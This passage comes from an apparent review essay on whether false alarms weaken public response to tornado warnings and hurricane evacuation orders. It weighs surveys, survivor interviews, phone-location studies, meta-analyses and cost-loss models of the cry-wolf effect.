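Surveys have given three different answers to this question. Jauernic and van den Broeke (2017) studied undergraduates in Nebraska, who put the false alarm ratio at 45% on average. According to *Cry Wolf Effect?*, students who gave higher estimates were less likely to seek shelter. Trainor found no relationship, and the southeastern surveys found the opposite. There, each additional point of perceived FAR multiplied the odds of having taken action by 1.008. For ten points that is

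1.008^10 ≈ 1.08

If 60% of people who gave one answer had acted, about 62% of otherwise similar people who answered ten points higher would have acted. The difference is small, but it appeared in both regressions, and a cry-wolf effect would have lowered the percentage instead of raising it.

Acting on warnings is more likely to make people notice false alarms than believing that warnings are usually false is to make people take them more seriously. Someone who carries two children to the hallway at 2 a.m. and waits twenty minutes will remember that no tornado came, and will later report more false alarms than a neighbour who slept through the same warning. This order of events is possible because the southeastern participants described past actions but gave their current opinion of false alarms.

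Interest in the weather could produce the same pattern, because people who follow forecasts closely hear more warnings and so have more correct and false ones to remember. In the same regressions, people who rated alerts as more *accurate* were also more likely to have acted, with odds 1.4% to 1.7% higher for each point. Attentive people might score high on perceived accuracy, perceived false alarms and action, which would explain the results more easily than both beliefs encouraging action. Some participants may also choose high numbers on any scale.

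The Nebraska students may have ignored warnings because they expected them to be false, as the cry-wolf effect predicts, but reverse causation could explain the result equally well. Students who did not take shelter during a warning had a reason to say afterwards that most warnings are false, because it made their decision look sensible. The undergraduates also differed from the southeastern participants in age, housing and probably experience of tornadoes, so both results could be correct for the people studied.

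Lim and colleagues also asked people directly how a false alarm would change their response to later warnings.

| After a false alarm, I am more likely to … | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| listen to future warnings and follow directions | 57.9% |
| look for more information before deciding whether to act | 55% |
| prepare for the next tornado warning | 49.5% |
| share future warnings | 49.1% |
| be critical of future warnings | 44.3% |
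| second-guess future warnings | 38.3% |

Most people said that a false alarm would make them listen more, which seems to contradict the cry-wolf effect. But people tend to agree with statements that make them sound responsible, and about 31% neither agreed nor disagreed with the statements. At least one in eight must have agreed both that they would follow directions and that they would check further before acting. The wish for more information matters most, because looking for it delays sheltering.

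### Relief after a false alarm

To see whether residents resent false alarms, Lim and colleagues asked how often people felt each of 17 emotions during a tornado warning and after one that proved false. About 1,900 people answered both questions. The figures below are the differences between the two answers on a five-point scale.

| Emotion | Change after a false alarm |
|---|---|
| Relief | +1.63 |
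| Gratitude | +1.38 |
| Fear | −1.18 |
| Uneasiness | −1.17 |
| Anxiety | −1.11 |
| Embarrassment | +0.12 |
| Anger | +0.03 |
| Contempt | +0.03 |

The increase in relief is unsurprising, because people feel relief once a danger has passed. The more informative result is that neither anger nor contempt changed significantly, so on average people did not report more hostility once they knew the warning had been false. Embarrassment increased only slightly. These results fit Trainor's survey, in which the largest group thought of a false alarm as a reasonable warning.

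A false alarm could weaken later responses without making anyone angry. People feel relieved whether or not they sheltered, and for those who didn't, the relief may confirm that staying put was safe. Breznitz's work on cancelled shocks is a reminder that fear and protective behaviour can also change separately. The questions were about how people usually feel, so the answers can't show whether those who felt most relieved after one warning sheltered during the next.

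### Sirens in Joplin

Interviews with survivors can give details that a five-point scale leaves out. The best-known accounts of people ignoring sirens come from Joplin, Missouri, where a tornado killed about 160 people in May 2011. The weather blog of KATV (2012), an Arkansas television station, has an account of interviews with residents, apparently taken from an official assessment. According to this account, a large number had become "desensitized or complacent" about sirens because they heard them so often, and some complained that the sirens sounded for dark clouds.

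These residents had grown used to the sirens, but they could still respond to other kinds of tornado warning. One woman was having dinner at a restaurant with her family when she received a text message about the tornado, then a phone call about a storm moving through Joplin. She became more convinced of the danger, and the family took shelter in the restaurant. For people like her, too many sirens might only delay a response while they look for confirmation.

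When a town tests its sirens or sounds them for a thunderstorm, residents hear another siren with no tornado, but the county's official tornado FAR doesn't change. The 6.8% of Trainor's participants who thought of a false alarm as a test or a fault probably had such soundings in mind. A town's sirens could therefore cause a cry-wolf effect that a comparison of county FARs would not detect.

Paul, Stimers and Caldas (2015) studied the same disaster in *Predictors of Compliance with Tornado Warnings Issued in Joplin, Missouri, in 2011*. In summarizing their result, *Cry Wolf Effect?* says in one place that frequent false alarms may have affected whether people responded, and in another that residents of an area with frequent false alarms did not respond in time. The first, more cautious version is easier to defend, because everyone in Joplin had lived with much the same sirens, including the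 people who sheltered promptly. To show that false alarms caused the delays, researchers would need to compare Joplin with a similar town that had fewer false alarms and was hit by a similar tornado.

### Complacency in southern Georgia

Demuth, Vickery and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Warning Compliance and Complacency by Examining How People Manage Risk*, came to a very different conclusion about people in the Southeast. On 22 January 2017, two EF3 tornadoes struck southern Georgia about twelve hours apart. The first killed 11 people in and around Adel before dawn, 19 minutes after forecasters had issued a warning. The second killed five people in the Albany area that afternoon. Its warning came just as the tornado touched down, though forecasters had issued several in the previous half-hour for counties already in the storm's path. The local forecast office issued more than 25 tornado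 warnings that day, which made the area a good place to study whether frequent warnings make people complacent.

Two of the researchers arrived three weeks later and went door to door, starting at the two manufactured-home parks where most of the victims had died. They spoke to 23 survivors in 19 interviews. They were looking for complacency in the strict sense of deliberately ignoring the threat and being unwilling to prepare for it.

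They found only one person who came close, a man they call Frank. He received the warning on his phone, and his wife told him to join her in the hallway. He stayed in his recliner because he had received many warnings and the tornadoes had always gone around him. The tornado killed his next-door neighbour. Frank blamed himself, not the Weather Service, and said he would listen next time.

Frank's reasoning is a very clear example of the cry-wolf effect, but if tornadoes really had gone around his house, some of the earlier warnings may have officially counted as hits. He had learned from close calls that tornadoes would miss him, not that forecasters were usually wrong. Close calls can therefore weaken a person's response even when they don't damage trust, and a county's official false-alarm ratio would not show this effect.

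Everyone else had paid attention and responded in some way. One man, Ken, started thinking about the storm days ahead and used a rangefinder to measure how far the nearest trees were from his house, so that he could choose the safest room. When the lightning woke him, he went outside to watch the storm and followed it on his phone's radar. Another man's wife phoned their daughter three times until she woke up and moved her family out of their bedrooms, which the tornado damaged, and into an older part of the house that escaped damage.

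Demuth and colleagues also found that many people had no safe place to go. Neither of the manufactured-home parks where people died had a storm shelter. If a survey asked these residents only whether they had taken shelter, researchers could easily mistake a lack of shelter for a lack of concern. The same mistake could distort comparisons between counties if those with more false alarms have fewer solid buildings.

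The interviews are good evidence against the idea that most people in the Southeast ignore tornado warnings. They are weaker evidence against the cry-wolf effect, because someone can pay close attention to a storm and still respond too late. Ken was standing outside watching lightning when he could have been in the room he had chosen. He was managing his risk by the researchers' definition, and he would be hard to call complacent. But if earlier false alarms had made him wait a little longer before going in, that delay would still be a cry-wolf effect.

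Walters and colleagues interviewed 45 Tennessee residents, chosen because an earlier study had identified them as having poor access to tornado warnings, little knowledge of them or an unsafe response to them. Most knew the official advice but still did things that the researchers considered unsafe. The main influences on their response were how close the tornado was, their past experience, and family and friends. That experience could include false alarms, but also a tornado that destroyed a neighbour's house.

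### What survivors can and can't tell researchers

Interviews of this kind are a good way to find out how people reached a decision. They show that a phone call from a relative can matter more than a siren, and that someone may want to shelter but have nowhere to go. A single clear case like Frank's is also enough to show that past warnings can lead a person to ignore the next one.

The interviews can't show how common it was to ignore the warning. One person in 23 is about 4%, but even if the researchers had chosen their interviewees at random, the true share could have been as high as about 22%. The researchers could also interview only survivors, so if people who ignored the warning were more likely to die, the interviews would underestimate their number. Six people declined to take part, two of them because of the emotional toll, and their stories may have differed.

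Memory is another problem, because survivors know how the storm ended and a small precaution may seem more deliberate afterwards than it did at the time. People who did nothing need an explanation, and false alarms are an easy one to give. The idea is familiar from the news, and Demuth and colleagues give eight examples of coverage that mentions public complacency. A Joplin resident who says he had stopped listening to sirens may be right about why he didn't take shelter, but he may also have been asleep, unsure where to go or slow to believe that this storm was different.

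The disaster can also change the opinions that researchers want to measure. When researchers interviewed Frank, he had just been through a devastating tornado that followed an accurate warning, and he had decided to take the next warning seriously. To find out how false alarms had affected his trust, they would have had to interview him before the tornado and then observe how he responded to the warning.

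## Repeated hurricane evacuations

The tornado surveys compared different people, each of whom described a single response. A more direct test compares the same person's decisions before and after a false alarm. Hurricanes make this possible because they threaten the same coasts repeatedly. In the summer of 1996, two hurricanes approached South Carolina within two months, and both missed it.

### Bertha and Fran

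The governor of South Carolina ordered almost identical coastal evacuations for Hurricanes Bertha and Fran. Both storms then struck North Carolina, and South Carolina got mostly wind damage. Dow and her fellow geographer Susan Cutter studied what residents had done (*Crying Wolf*, Dow 1998). Less than two weeks after Fran, their team interviewed people for five to ten minutes at the entrances of large grocery and discount stores. About three-quarters of those they approached took part. The South Carolina results come from 128 people in Hilton Head and 143 in Myrtle Beach.

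Of these residents, 42% left for Bertha and 60% left for Fran, which was the stronger storm. Dow also reports that 76% made the same choice both times. Together these figures show which way the other 24% switched. If *x* is the percentage who left only for Bertha and *y* is the percentage who left only for Fran,

x + y = 24

y − x = 60 − 42 = 18

so *x* is 3 and *y* is 21. The full table is then:

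| | Left for Fran | Stayed for Fran | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Left for Bertha** | 39% | 3% | 42% |
| **Stayed for Bertha** | 21% | 37% | 58% |
| **Total** | 60% | 40% | 100% |

The clearest sign of a cry-wolf effect would be people who left for Bertha, found they could have stayed, and then stayed for Fran. Only about 3%, or eight people, did this. About 93% of those who left for Bertha left again for Fran. The numbers are approximate because Dow rounded the percentages and some residents had been in the area for only one of the storms.

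Dow and Cutter asked people why they had switched, but report reasons only for leaving and staying in general. People who left gave the governor's order and media reports as their main reason about equally often. Others cited children, pets, work, vacation plans or possible flooding. Those who stayed mostly thought the storm probably wouldn't hit them hard or their home was safe. About 7% stayed because of work.

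Residents' answers about future hurricanes also suggest that the false alarms did little harm. A third said they would leave next time, 48% said it would depend, and 21% said they would not. Only a few of those who said no blamed the recent misses; one complained that "government leaders cried wolf too often". Of those who said no, 81% had stayed for both storms. The other 11 people, about 4% of the sample, had left at least once that summer.

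Dow concludes that false alarms played only a minor role in evacuation decisions, but she believes they seriously damaged the credibility of officials. Asked for the most reliable source of information, 15% to 18% of people named the Weather Channel and only 6% to 8% named the governor's office. The survey has no figures from before Bertha, so it can't show that officials had lost credibility. Residents may never have thought of the governor as a source of weather information.

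### What two storms can establish

Dow and Cutter's results make it very unlikely that one false alarm leads most people to ignore the next evacuation order. The results don't rule out a smaller effect, because Fran was stronger than Bertha. If 66% of residents would have left for Fran had Bertha never happened, then Bertha's false alarm lowered the evacuation rate for Fran by six percentage points, even though the rate rose from 42% to 60% between the two storms. To detect such an effect, researchers would need a similar group of people who were ordered to evacuate for Fran but not for Bertha.

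The survey also measured the effect of only one additional false alarm, but the cry-wolf effect is supposed to build up over many false alarms. About 76% of the residents had faced a hurricane threat before 1996, so their opinion of evacuation orders probably didn't depend on Bertha alone.

Some of the people who stayed may have had no reason to leave, because the orders covered barrier islands, beachfront and low-lying property, and land east of the Intracoastal Waterway, and shoppers at a Myrtle Beach supermarket could have lived farther inland. This may partly explain why evacuation rates were far below the 90% or more that earlier researchers found in the most exposed areas. Residents also described both decisions in one interview, and some may have made their choices sound more consistent than they were.

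### Pooled studies of unnecessary evacuations

In the meta-analysis *Who Leaves and Who Stays?*, Huang, Lindell and Prater (2016) combined the results of 38 studies of actual hurricane evacuations and 11 of hypothetical ones. They found that official warnings, living in a mobile home or a high-risk area, and seeing other people leave had consistent effects on evacuation.

An earlier version of the analysis gives a figure for false alarms. Huang (2014), in *Households’ Evacuation Decision in Response to Hurricanes Katrina and Rita*, defines an "unnecessary" evacuation as one from an area that the hurricane then didn't strike. Of his 35 studies of actual evacuations, only five tested whether this experience affected later decisions. He averaged their correlations, giving larger samples more weight:

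r̄ = Σ(nᵢ × rᵢ) / Σnᵢ

Here *rᵢ* is the correlation in each study and *nᵢ* is its sample size. Four of the five correlations were negative, meaning that people in those studies who had evacuated unnecessarily were less likely to leave the next time. The average correlation was −0.06 (95% confidence interval −0.15 to 0.04), which was not statistically significant.

If half of a community had evacuated unnecessarily before, and about half of everyone left for the next storm, a correlation of −0.06 would mean that 47% of the people who had evacuated unnecessarily left, compared with 53% of the others. The interval around this 6-point reduction runs from a 15-point reduction to a 4-point increase. By comparison, the average correlation between living in a high-risk area and evacuating was 0.17.

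Five studies are fewer than the six that Huang himself set as the minimum for drawing conclusions. His confidence interval also seems to describe a single study of average size instead of the average of all five. He calculates it as

r̄ ± 1.96 × (1 − r̄²) / √(N − 1)

and its width implies an *N* of roughly 400, which is plausible for one study but too small for five. If the five studies had about 2,000 participants between them and measured the same effect, the interval should be about −0.10 to −0.02, which excludes zero. But the individual correlations ranged from −0.16 to 0.15, so they probably did not measure the same effect. Allowing for these differences would widen the interval to something like −0.17 to 0.05. The average is therefore compatible with either no effect or a moderate cry-wolf effect.

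A bigger problem is that only people who evacuate can evacuate unnecessarily. Bertha missed South Carolina, so everyone who evacuated there did so unnecessarily. In the table for Bertha and Fran, the correlation between leaving for the first storm and leaving for the second is about +0.57. Some people may leave every time because they live near the water, own a car or worry more about storms. This is a more likely explanation for the correlation than unnecessary evacuations making people much more willing to leave. Comparing people who have evacuated unnecessarily with everyone else can therefore hide a cry-wolf effect.

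Survey wording can create the opposite distortion. If researchers ask people whether an earlier evacuation was unnecessary, those who already distrust the authorities may be more likely to say yes. They might also be more likely to stay home next time, even if the false alarm had no effect on their decision.

*Social Factors as Modifiers of Hurricane Irene Evacuation Behavior* cites several studies in which people who had stayed home through a hurricane unharmed were less likely to evacuate. But surveys often ask only about hurricane experience in general, which could include either a harmless night at home or the loss of a roof. In Huang's 17 studies of actual evacuations that measured general experience, its average correlation with leaving was just 0.02, possibly because the effects of these different experiences cancel out.

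### Later seasons

Each summer the press suggests again that Floridians have grown tired of warnings. WKMG's *Hurricane fatigue* (2026) quotes mental health experts who say that repeated threats can leave people emotionally exhausted and less likely to respond. This is plausible, but exhaustion is different from disbelief, since someone who trusts the forecast completely may still be too exhausted to spend another night in a shelter.

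Four hurricanes struck Florida in 2004, making the season a severe test of fatigue. Smith and McCarty (2006), in *Florida's 2004 Hurricane Season*, describe surveys of about 1,900 households statewide and more than 11,500 in the areas with the most damage. Smith and McCarty (2009) report that about a quarter of the population left home for at least one storm, and many people left several times. The strength of the hurricane and the vulnerability of the home most affected whether people evacuated.

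The researchers surveyed people after the season, so they relied on memories of up to four storms. The surveys are also only a limited test of false alarms, because every hurricane hit Florida. A household that evacuated unnecessarily for one storm might have lost its roof to another three weeks later, and that loss could easily have outweighed any cry-wolf effect.

Mobile phone data lets researchers observe evacuations without relying on people's memories. *Constructing Evacuation Evolution Patterns and Decisions Using Mobile Device Location Data* (2021) used more than 11 billion location records to infer whether 807,623 Floridians left home for Hurricane Irma in 2017. It also examined how evacuation orders, living in a low-lying neighbourhood and usual travel habits affected those decisions. The study observed each person's response to only one hurricane, so it couldn't test whether a false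 alarm had changed that response.

In *Can visits to certain businesses help predict evacuation decisions in real time?*, Anyidoho, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used phone data from Hurricanes Dorian (2019), Ida (2021) and Ian (2022) to study whether trips to certain businesses could predict who was about to leave. They did not test whether the outcome of one evacuation influenced the next.

Hurricanes Helene and Milton struck the southeastern United States about two weeks apart in 2024. The day before Milton's landfall, the aid organization Direct Relief's *As Hurricane Milton Closes In, Population Data Show Slow Evacuations* (2024) reported that people around Tampa Bay were moving inland slowly. After the storm, Harvard Gazette's *Amid Hurricane Milton’s devastation, a sliver of good news* (2024) reported that phone data suggested the evacuation orders had worked. Many people may have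 left late, which would be consistent with both reports.

Hurricane Milton was a poor test of the cry-wolf effect because Hurricane Helene had just brought a destructive storm surge to Florida's Gulf coast, giving residents recent evidence that hurricane warnings could be right. A researcher interviewed by WUSF (2025), a Tampa public radio station, expected Helene's surge and Milton's close approach to influence future evacuation decisions. At the time, her team was surveying residents about what they would do differently.

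The study *Adaptive mobility responses during Hurricanes Helene and Milton in 2024* used 3.56 billion mobile device records to compare regions. Before Milton, travel out of coastal areas with frequent hurricanes rose sharply. Columbia University Mailman School of Public Health's *Hurricane Evacuation Patterns Differ Based on Where the Storm Hits* reports that people in inland areas, where Helene did most of its damage, were more likely to stay put. One might expect the opposite pattern if frequent warnings wore people out, but the two regions faced different storms and dangers, so the comparison provides little evidence of what an individual learns from a false alarm.

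Following the same people over several years avoids this problem. *A longitudinal investigation of risk perceptions and adaptation behavior* surveyed a panel of Texans and Floridians five times over four and a half years, starting just before Irma. It was designed to study how repeated storms affect the way people perceive risk and prepare. A similar panel could record each evacuation order, what people did and whether the storm reached them.

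Phone data could provide an even better test. If officials evacuated two neighbouring counties and a late change in the hurricane's track spared one of them, researchers could identify the people who had left each county and compare how many left for the next storm. Everyone in the comparison would have evacuated before, and the storm's track would have determined whose evacuation was unnecessary. As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published such a study. Researchers would still need many pairs of counties, because damage in the county that was hit could also change how its residents respond.

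### Claims that warnings are exaggerated

People can also doubt a warning because someone tells them it is exaggerated. Forecasters worried about this before Hurricane Sandy in 2012. According to PrepareCenter's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, the National Weather Service urged anyone who thought the storm was over-hyped to err on the side of caution.

On 5 September 2017, five days before Irma reached Florida, the talk-radio host Rush Limbaugh told his large audience that there was a desire to use fear of hurricanes to advance a climate-change agenda. In *Political storms*, Long, Chen and Rohla (2020) used location data from 2.7 million phones in Florida and Texas to test whether such claims influenced evacuations. They estimated each owner's vote in the 2016 presidential election from the results in the precinct where the phone was usually located at night.

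The researchers counted someone as having evacuated if they spent more than 24 hours at least 100 metres from home around the time of the hurricane alerts. About 34% of likely Trump voters evacuated for Hurricane Irma, compared with 45% of likely Clinton voters. The gap remained at 10 to 11 percentage points when the researchers compared people living within 150 metres of each other and adjusted for demographic differences.

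Local false alarms can't easily explain this partisan gap, because neighbours 150 metres apart had generally received the same hurricane warnings over the years, and the same storms had missed them. PsyPost's *Trump voters were significantly less likely to evacuate before Hurricane Irma* reports that the researchers found no such gap in Florida for Hurricane Matthew in 2016, or in Texas for Hurricane Harvey a few weeks before Irma.

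The timing is also consistent with an effect of Limbaugh's broadcast. UCLA Anderson Review's *Amid Unfounded ‘Hurricane Skepticism,’ Trump Voters Were Less Likely to Evacuate* reports that the two groups left at about the same rate in the two days before the broadcast. The gap was widest on 6 and 7 September, when Google searches for "Rush Limbaugh hurricane" also peaked.

This doesn't quite prove that the broadcast kept people at home. Few people of either party had much reason to leave a week before landfall, so a party difference might not have appeared until more people began evacuating. The researchers also didn't know who had listened to Limbaugh, and other commentators and news reports were spreading similar doubts. A lasting party difference is less likely because there was no gap in the earlier storms, but Harvey was in another state and Matthew came before the election.

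Public claims of exaggeration probably reduced evacuation, though how much of the gap they caused is uncertain. The 11-point gap corresponds to a correlation of about −0.11, nearly twice the average that Huang found for unnecessary evacuations. A false alarm might also make such claims more persuasive, since a commentator can point to the last hurricane that missed. Long and colleagues' comparison of neighbours can't test this, because both groups had experienced the same false alarms.

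### Why hurricanes are a different test from tornadoes

Evacuating costs far more than sheltering from a tornado. Allen (2018) reported for NPR that a typical family spends about $1,000, and that evacuations also bring traffic accidents and stress-related health problems. By the same reasoning as in the road-salting experiment, a family that expects evacuating to prevent a $20,000 loss should leave if the order has more than a 5% chance of being necessary (1,000 / 20,000). If twenty minutes in a basement costs $10 and prevents the same loss, the family should shelter from a tornado at any chance above 0.05%. A run of false alarms could plausibly push someone's estimate below 5% but is unlikely to push it below 0.05%, which makes Dow and Cutter's result more striking.

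The effect of evacuation costs can also be mistaken for a cry-wolf effect. A family that spends its savings on a needless evacuation in July may not be able to afford another in September, even if it still trusts the forecast. A survey or phone study would record only that the family left once and then stayed. Researchers would have to ask about money to tell whether cost or distrust kept the family home.

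Hurricanes also give people much more time to decide. *Hurricane Evacuation Laws in Eight Southern U.S. Coastal States* notes that state officials receive notice about 120 hours before a possible disaster, and that evacuation plans typically begin within 72 hours of landfall. During those days residents can follow the forecast, talk to their neighbours and watch who else is leaving. With this information about the current storm, they need to rely less on how earlier warnings turned out.

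People can also wait before deciding whether to evacuate. Hilton Head has only one road off the island, and confusion during the Bertha evacuation caused a large traffic jam. Dow found that some residents put off leaving and then stayed once it was clear that the storm would land much farther north. Waiting spared them an unnecessary evacuation, which could encourage them to wait again. The same habit is more immediately dangerous during a tornado warning, when people may have only minutes to act.

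Most people receive few evacuation orders. Residents in the southeastern tornado surveys averaged two or three county warnings a year, while a coastal family might receive only a few evacuation orders in a decade, too few to estimate reliably how often they are false. If one of the family's two previous evacuations was necessary, a single new false alarm lowers the share of necessary evacuations from 50% to 33%.

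The small number of storms limits researchers too. Long and colleagues had data from 2.7 million phones but only three hurricanes, each with its own track, strength and news coverage. Data from more phones would make the estimated evacuation rate for each storm more precise, but wouldn't show how people respond to hurricanes in general. Trainor's survey of 17 tornado events had a similar weakness.

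Finally, a hurricane that misses one state often strikes another. After Bertha and Fran, South Carolinians could see the damage in North Carolina on television. Under the close-call model, they might have regarded their own evacuations as sensible precautions that turned out to be unnecessary. Dow and Cutter therefore tested how people respond after a visible disaster narrowly misses them. People might be less forgiving if the storm had died at sea and harmed no one. Tornado warnings often end with no tornado nearby, which leaves residents with much less evidence that the danger was real.

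## Comparing the laboratory and field results

The laboratory and field studies measured past false alarms in different ways, and their outcomes range from decisions about salting an imaginary road to tornado deaths, so an average of their results would mean little. The table groups the results by type of outcome and, where possible, gives the effect of a ten-percentage-point rise in the false alarm ratio (FAR).

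| Study | Past false alarms | Response | Direction | Effect of ten more points of FAR | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Laboratory choices* | | | | | |
| Bliss and colleagues | Ratio set at 25%, 50% or 75% | Alarms answered | Weaker | About 10 points fewer alarms answered | No real danger |
| LeClerc and Joslyn | Ratio of 53% to 68% | Following advice | Mixed | Can't be separated from misses | Misses changed too |
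| Hembach-Stunden and colleagues | Ratio of about 25% or 58% | Points offered for protection | Weaker | About 2% fewer points | Small stakes, ten minutes |
| *Deaths and injuries* | | | | | |
| *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* | Area's ratio over one or two years | Deaths, injuries | More casualties | Very roughly 10% to 25% more deaths | Size depends on how the ratio is defined |
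| Sutter and Simmons | State's ratio over the previous year | Deaths, injuries | More casualties | 8% more deaths, 7% more injuries | Few independent cases |
| Cho and Kurdzo | Ratio along the tornado's path | Deaths and injuries combined | More casualties | 6% more | Ratio includes later warnings |
| *Reported action* | | | | | |
| Trainor and colleagues | County ratio over three years | Any action; sheltering | Weaker | Odds ratios of 0.82 and 0.61 | Only 17 events |
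| *Cry Wolf Effect?* | County ratio over five years | Physical action | No clear effect | Odds ratios of 1.06 and 1.03 | Old memories, broad definition of action |
| Dow | One missed hurricane | Leaving for the next one | No visible fall | Can't be computed | Second storm was stronger |
| Huang | An unnecessary evacuation | Leaving for a later storm | Slightly weaker, not significant | Can't be computed | Only five studies |
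| *Intentions* | | | | | |
| *False Alarms and Missed Events* | Recorded and perceived errors | Response to an imagined warning | Weaker, through trust | Can't be computed | Imagined warning |
| Lindell and colleagues | Earlier experience of false alarms | Expected sheltering | Slightly weaker, not significant | Can't be computed | Expectations only |

All three casualty analyses had results in the same direction, though two are by the same researchers and all three cover overlapping years. Only the two tornado surveys of what people did directly contradict each other.

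It is possible to check whether the surveys and the casualty records fit together. Ugarov, in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, a study of the costs and benefits of tornado warnings, estimates that protective action removes about 64% of the risk of death for someone in a permanent home. He assumes that 60% of the people in a tornado's path act on a warning. If the ratio rises from 75% to 85%, the change in casualties from tornadoes with a warning is

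(1 − 0.64 × new response) / (1 − 0.64 × old response)

| Size of the cry-wolf effect | Response at 75% FAR | Response at 85% FAR | Casualties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict probability matching | 25% | 15% | 8% more |
| As in Trainor's survey, any action | 60% | 55% | 5% more |
| As in Hembach-Stunden's experiment | 60% | 59% | 1% to 2% more |
| As in the southeastern surveys | 60% | 61% | 1% fewer |

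The drop in action that Trainor found is about the right size to produce the 6% to 8% increases in the two later casualty analyses. This agreement mildly supports both results, since the data and methods were quite different. But strict matching would produce a similar increase, because matchers shelter so seldom that a further drop removes little protection. To test for matching, researchers would have to look at how many people respond in the first place.

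### Do people match probabilities?

At a false alarm ratio of 75%, strict matching predicts that people respond to about a quarter of warnings. Ugarov collected 718 responses by post and 403 online, and used those from the 20 states where strong tornadoes are most common for their size. He asked people to imagine being at home with their family at 7 p.m. when a tornado warning came. About 55% said they would shelter at home or nearby, more than twice the prediction. Roughly a third said they would look for more information without sheltering. If that counts as a response, more than 90% would respond.

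These results measure intentions rather than actions. In the online sample, a sizable share of people said they would protect themselves even if the chance of a tornado was zero. Ugarov takes this as a sign that people overstate how careful they would be.

Reported behaviour is less impressive, with only about 37% of Trainor's sample sheltering. Ugarov interprets earlier studies as showing that around 30% of people respond across a warned county, which is close to the 25% that matching predicts. But the figure is 70% to 90% for people in the path of a tornado, or when the tornado is strong. Strict matchers would respond at the same low rate in all these cases. Survivors may exaggerate how promptly they acted, but probably not by enough to raise the rate from 25% to 70%.

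A better explanation for the county figure is that people may shelter only once they see or hear that the tornado is heading for them. Over many warnings, they would shelter about as rarely as a matcher, but usually on the right occasions. A low response across a county therefore isn't evidence of distrust. Maciag (2025), in a conference poster on a survey, reports that people's most common actions during a warning were moving to shelter and continuing to monitor the storm.

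A looser version of matching, in which people match their own estimate of the false alarm ratio instead of the official one, fits the average responses, but probably by coincidence. The average estimate was 39% in the southeastern surveys and 45% among the Nebraska students, which would imply responding to 61% or 55% of warnings, very near what Ugarov's respondents said they would do. But if people matched this way, someone whose estimate was ten points higher would respond to ten percentage points fewer warnings. Of the three surveys that compared people's estimates with their response, only the Nebraska one found anything like this.

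### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

The rule for salting roads, which weighs the cost of acting against the loss it prevents, may also explain why people put up with a high false alarm ratio. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, apply it to Aesop's villagers. If responding costs *C*, and failing to respond to a real wolf costs *L*, the villagers should respond whenever the probability *p* of a wolf satisfies

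p × L > C, or p > C / L

If six villagers each lose an hour's work at $10 an hour, responding to a cry costs them $60. A wolf that takes three sheep worth $200 each costs them $600. They should therefore respond to any cry with more than a 10% chance of being true. In the fable they give up after two or three false alarms, which suggests to Roulston and Smith that they hadn't compared these costs.

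Ugarov's respondents seem more tolerant than the villagers. He asked what they would do at different chances of a tornado within ten miles. In the online sample, 59% would take some action at 10%. In the postal sample, 60% would do so at 20%, the lowest chance on the form. An ordinary warning implies a higher chance than either. With a false alarm ratio of 70%, a tornado follows 30% of warnings, and a circle with a ten-mile radius is somewhat larger than the average warned area:

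0.30 × 314 / 272 ≈ 35%

Most people say they would act on odds well below those of an ordinary warning, so the false alarm ratio could rise quite a lot before they had reason to stop responding.

This explanation has two problems. First, "action" again includes looking for information, which takes almost no effort, so a low threshold for acting may not be a low threshold for sheltering. Second, people may not realize that an ordinary warning implies only a 35% chance, so some of their apparent tolerance of false alarms may just be ignorance of how common false alarms are. Among residents of permanent homes, about 58% would act at a stated chance of 20%, 80% at 40% and 91% at 60%. More than 90% of all respondents would act on an ordinary warning, as if it meant a chance of about 60%.

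Whether sheltering is worthwhile is a surprisingly close question. Tornadoes damage so little ground that even if one is certain to strike somewhere within ten miles, it will hit a particular house only about one time in 1,000. Ugarov values a life at $11.13 million, and his figures imply that sheltering in a permanent home is worth $16.76 an hour in reduced risk when a tornado is certain, or $5.87 when the chance is 35%. He values an average hour of people's time at $9.80, so sheltering for the whole of an ordinary warning isn't worthwhile. The chance of a tornado would have to reach nearly 60%. Many people's time is worth less than $9.80 an hour in the evening, and someone already asleep in a basement loses nothing. For everyone else, it makes sense to check the television first and shelter if the tornado is coming.

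Leaving a mobile home for a sturdier building is worth about $67 an hour during an ordinary warning, because the risk of staying is so much greater. Yet 47.5% of the mobile-home residents would not protect themselves at any stated chance, even 100%. Ugarov attributes this to the high cost of getting to safety. Reducing the false alarm ratio would do little to help these residents.

### If people won't tolerate false alarms

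The cost rule describes what people should do. Roulston and Smith also model what happens if too many false alarms put people off. Forecasters issue a warning when the probability of severe weather exceeds a threshold *w*, and the share of people who comply is

q = w^λ

The parameter λ measures the strength of the cry-wolf effect. If λ is zero, everyone complies. The larger λ is, the faster compliance falls as forecasters warn on weaker evidence.

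In the simplest version, λ is 1, every forecast probability from 0% to 100% is equally common, and acting costs next to nothing. The share of possible losses that warnings prevent is then *w* × (1 − *w*²), which is compliance multiplied by the share of severe weather that gets a warning. To find the best threshold, set the slope to zero:

1 − 3w² = 0, so w = 1 / √3 ≈ 58%

If people complied with every warning, forecasters should warn at almost any probability, because acting on one is nearly free. With this much intolerance of false alarms, they should wait until severe weather is more likely than not. Roulston and Smith note that the UK Met Office used a similar threshold, 60%, for its early warnings of severe weather.

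That threshold of 58% would be a poor choice for tornadoes because it would eliminate nearly all warnings. Ugarov simulated the probabilities that forecasters could give with current skill, and only 2.5% were above 50%. Roulston and Smith find the same difficulty in a more realistic version of their model, where confident forecasts are rare. If people are also very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold reduces total costs by less than 5%. Raising it helps most when confident forecasts are common and people are only mildly intolerant of false alarms.

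Nobody has measured λ for tornado warnings, and the two papers make opposite assumptions about it. Ugarov wants forecasters to publish probabilities and to issue alerts at 10% or even 5%, which he estimates would save about seven more lives a year. His calculation assumes that people's stated response to each probability stays fixed. If nine in ten alerts were false alarms, people might not keep responding as they said they would. Stating the probability should help, as it did in LeClerc's road-salting experiment, because people who are told the chance is 10% know that a tornado probably won't come. But no one has tested this with real residents over several years.

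### Why the field effects look smaller

The cry-wolf effect may be weaker in the field because residents, unlike laboratory participants, seldom find out for certain that an alarm was false. The near-zero correlation between counties' false-alarm ratios and residents' estimates of them in the southeastern surveys strongly supports this explanation. The hurricane evidence counts against it, because everyone in Myrtle Beach knew that Bertha had missed, and nearly all of those who had evacuated for it still evacuated for Fran. Poor feedback can explain a weak effect for tornadoes, but something else must have kept people responding to hurricane warnings.

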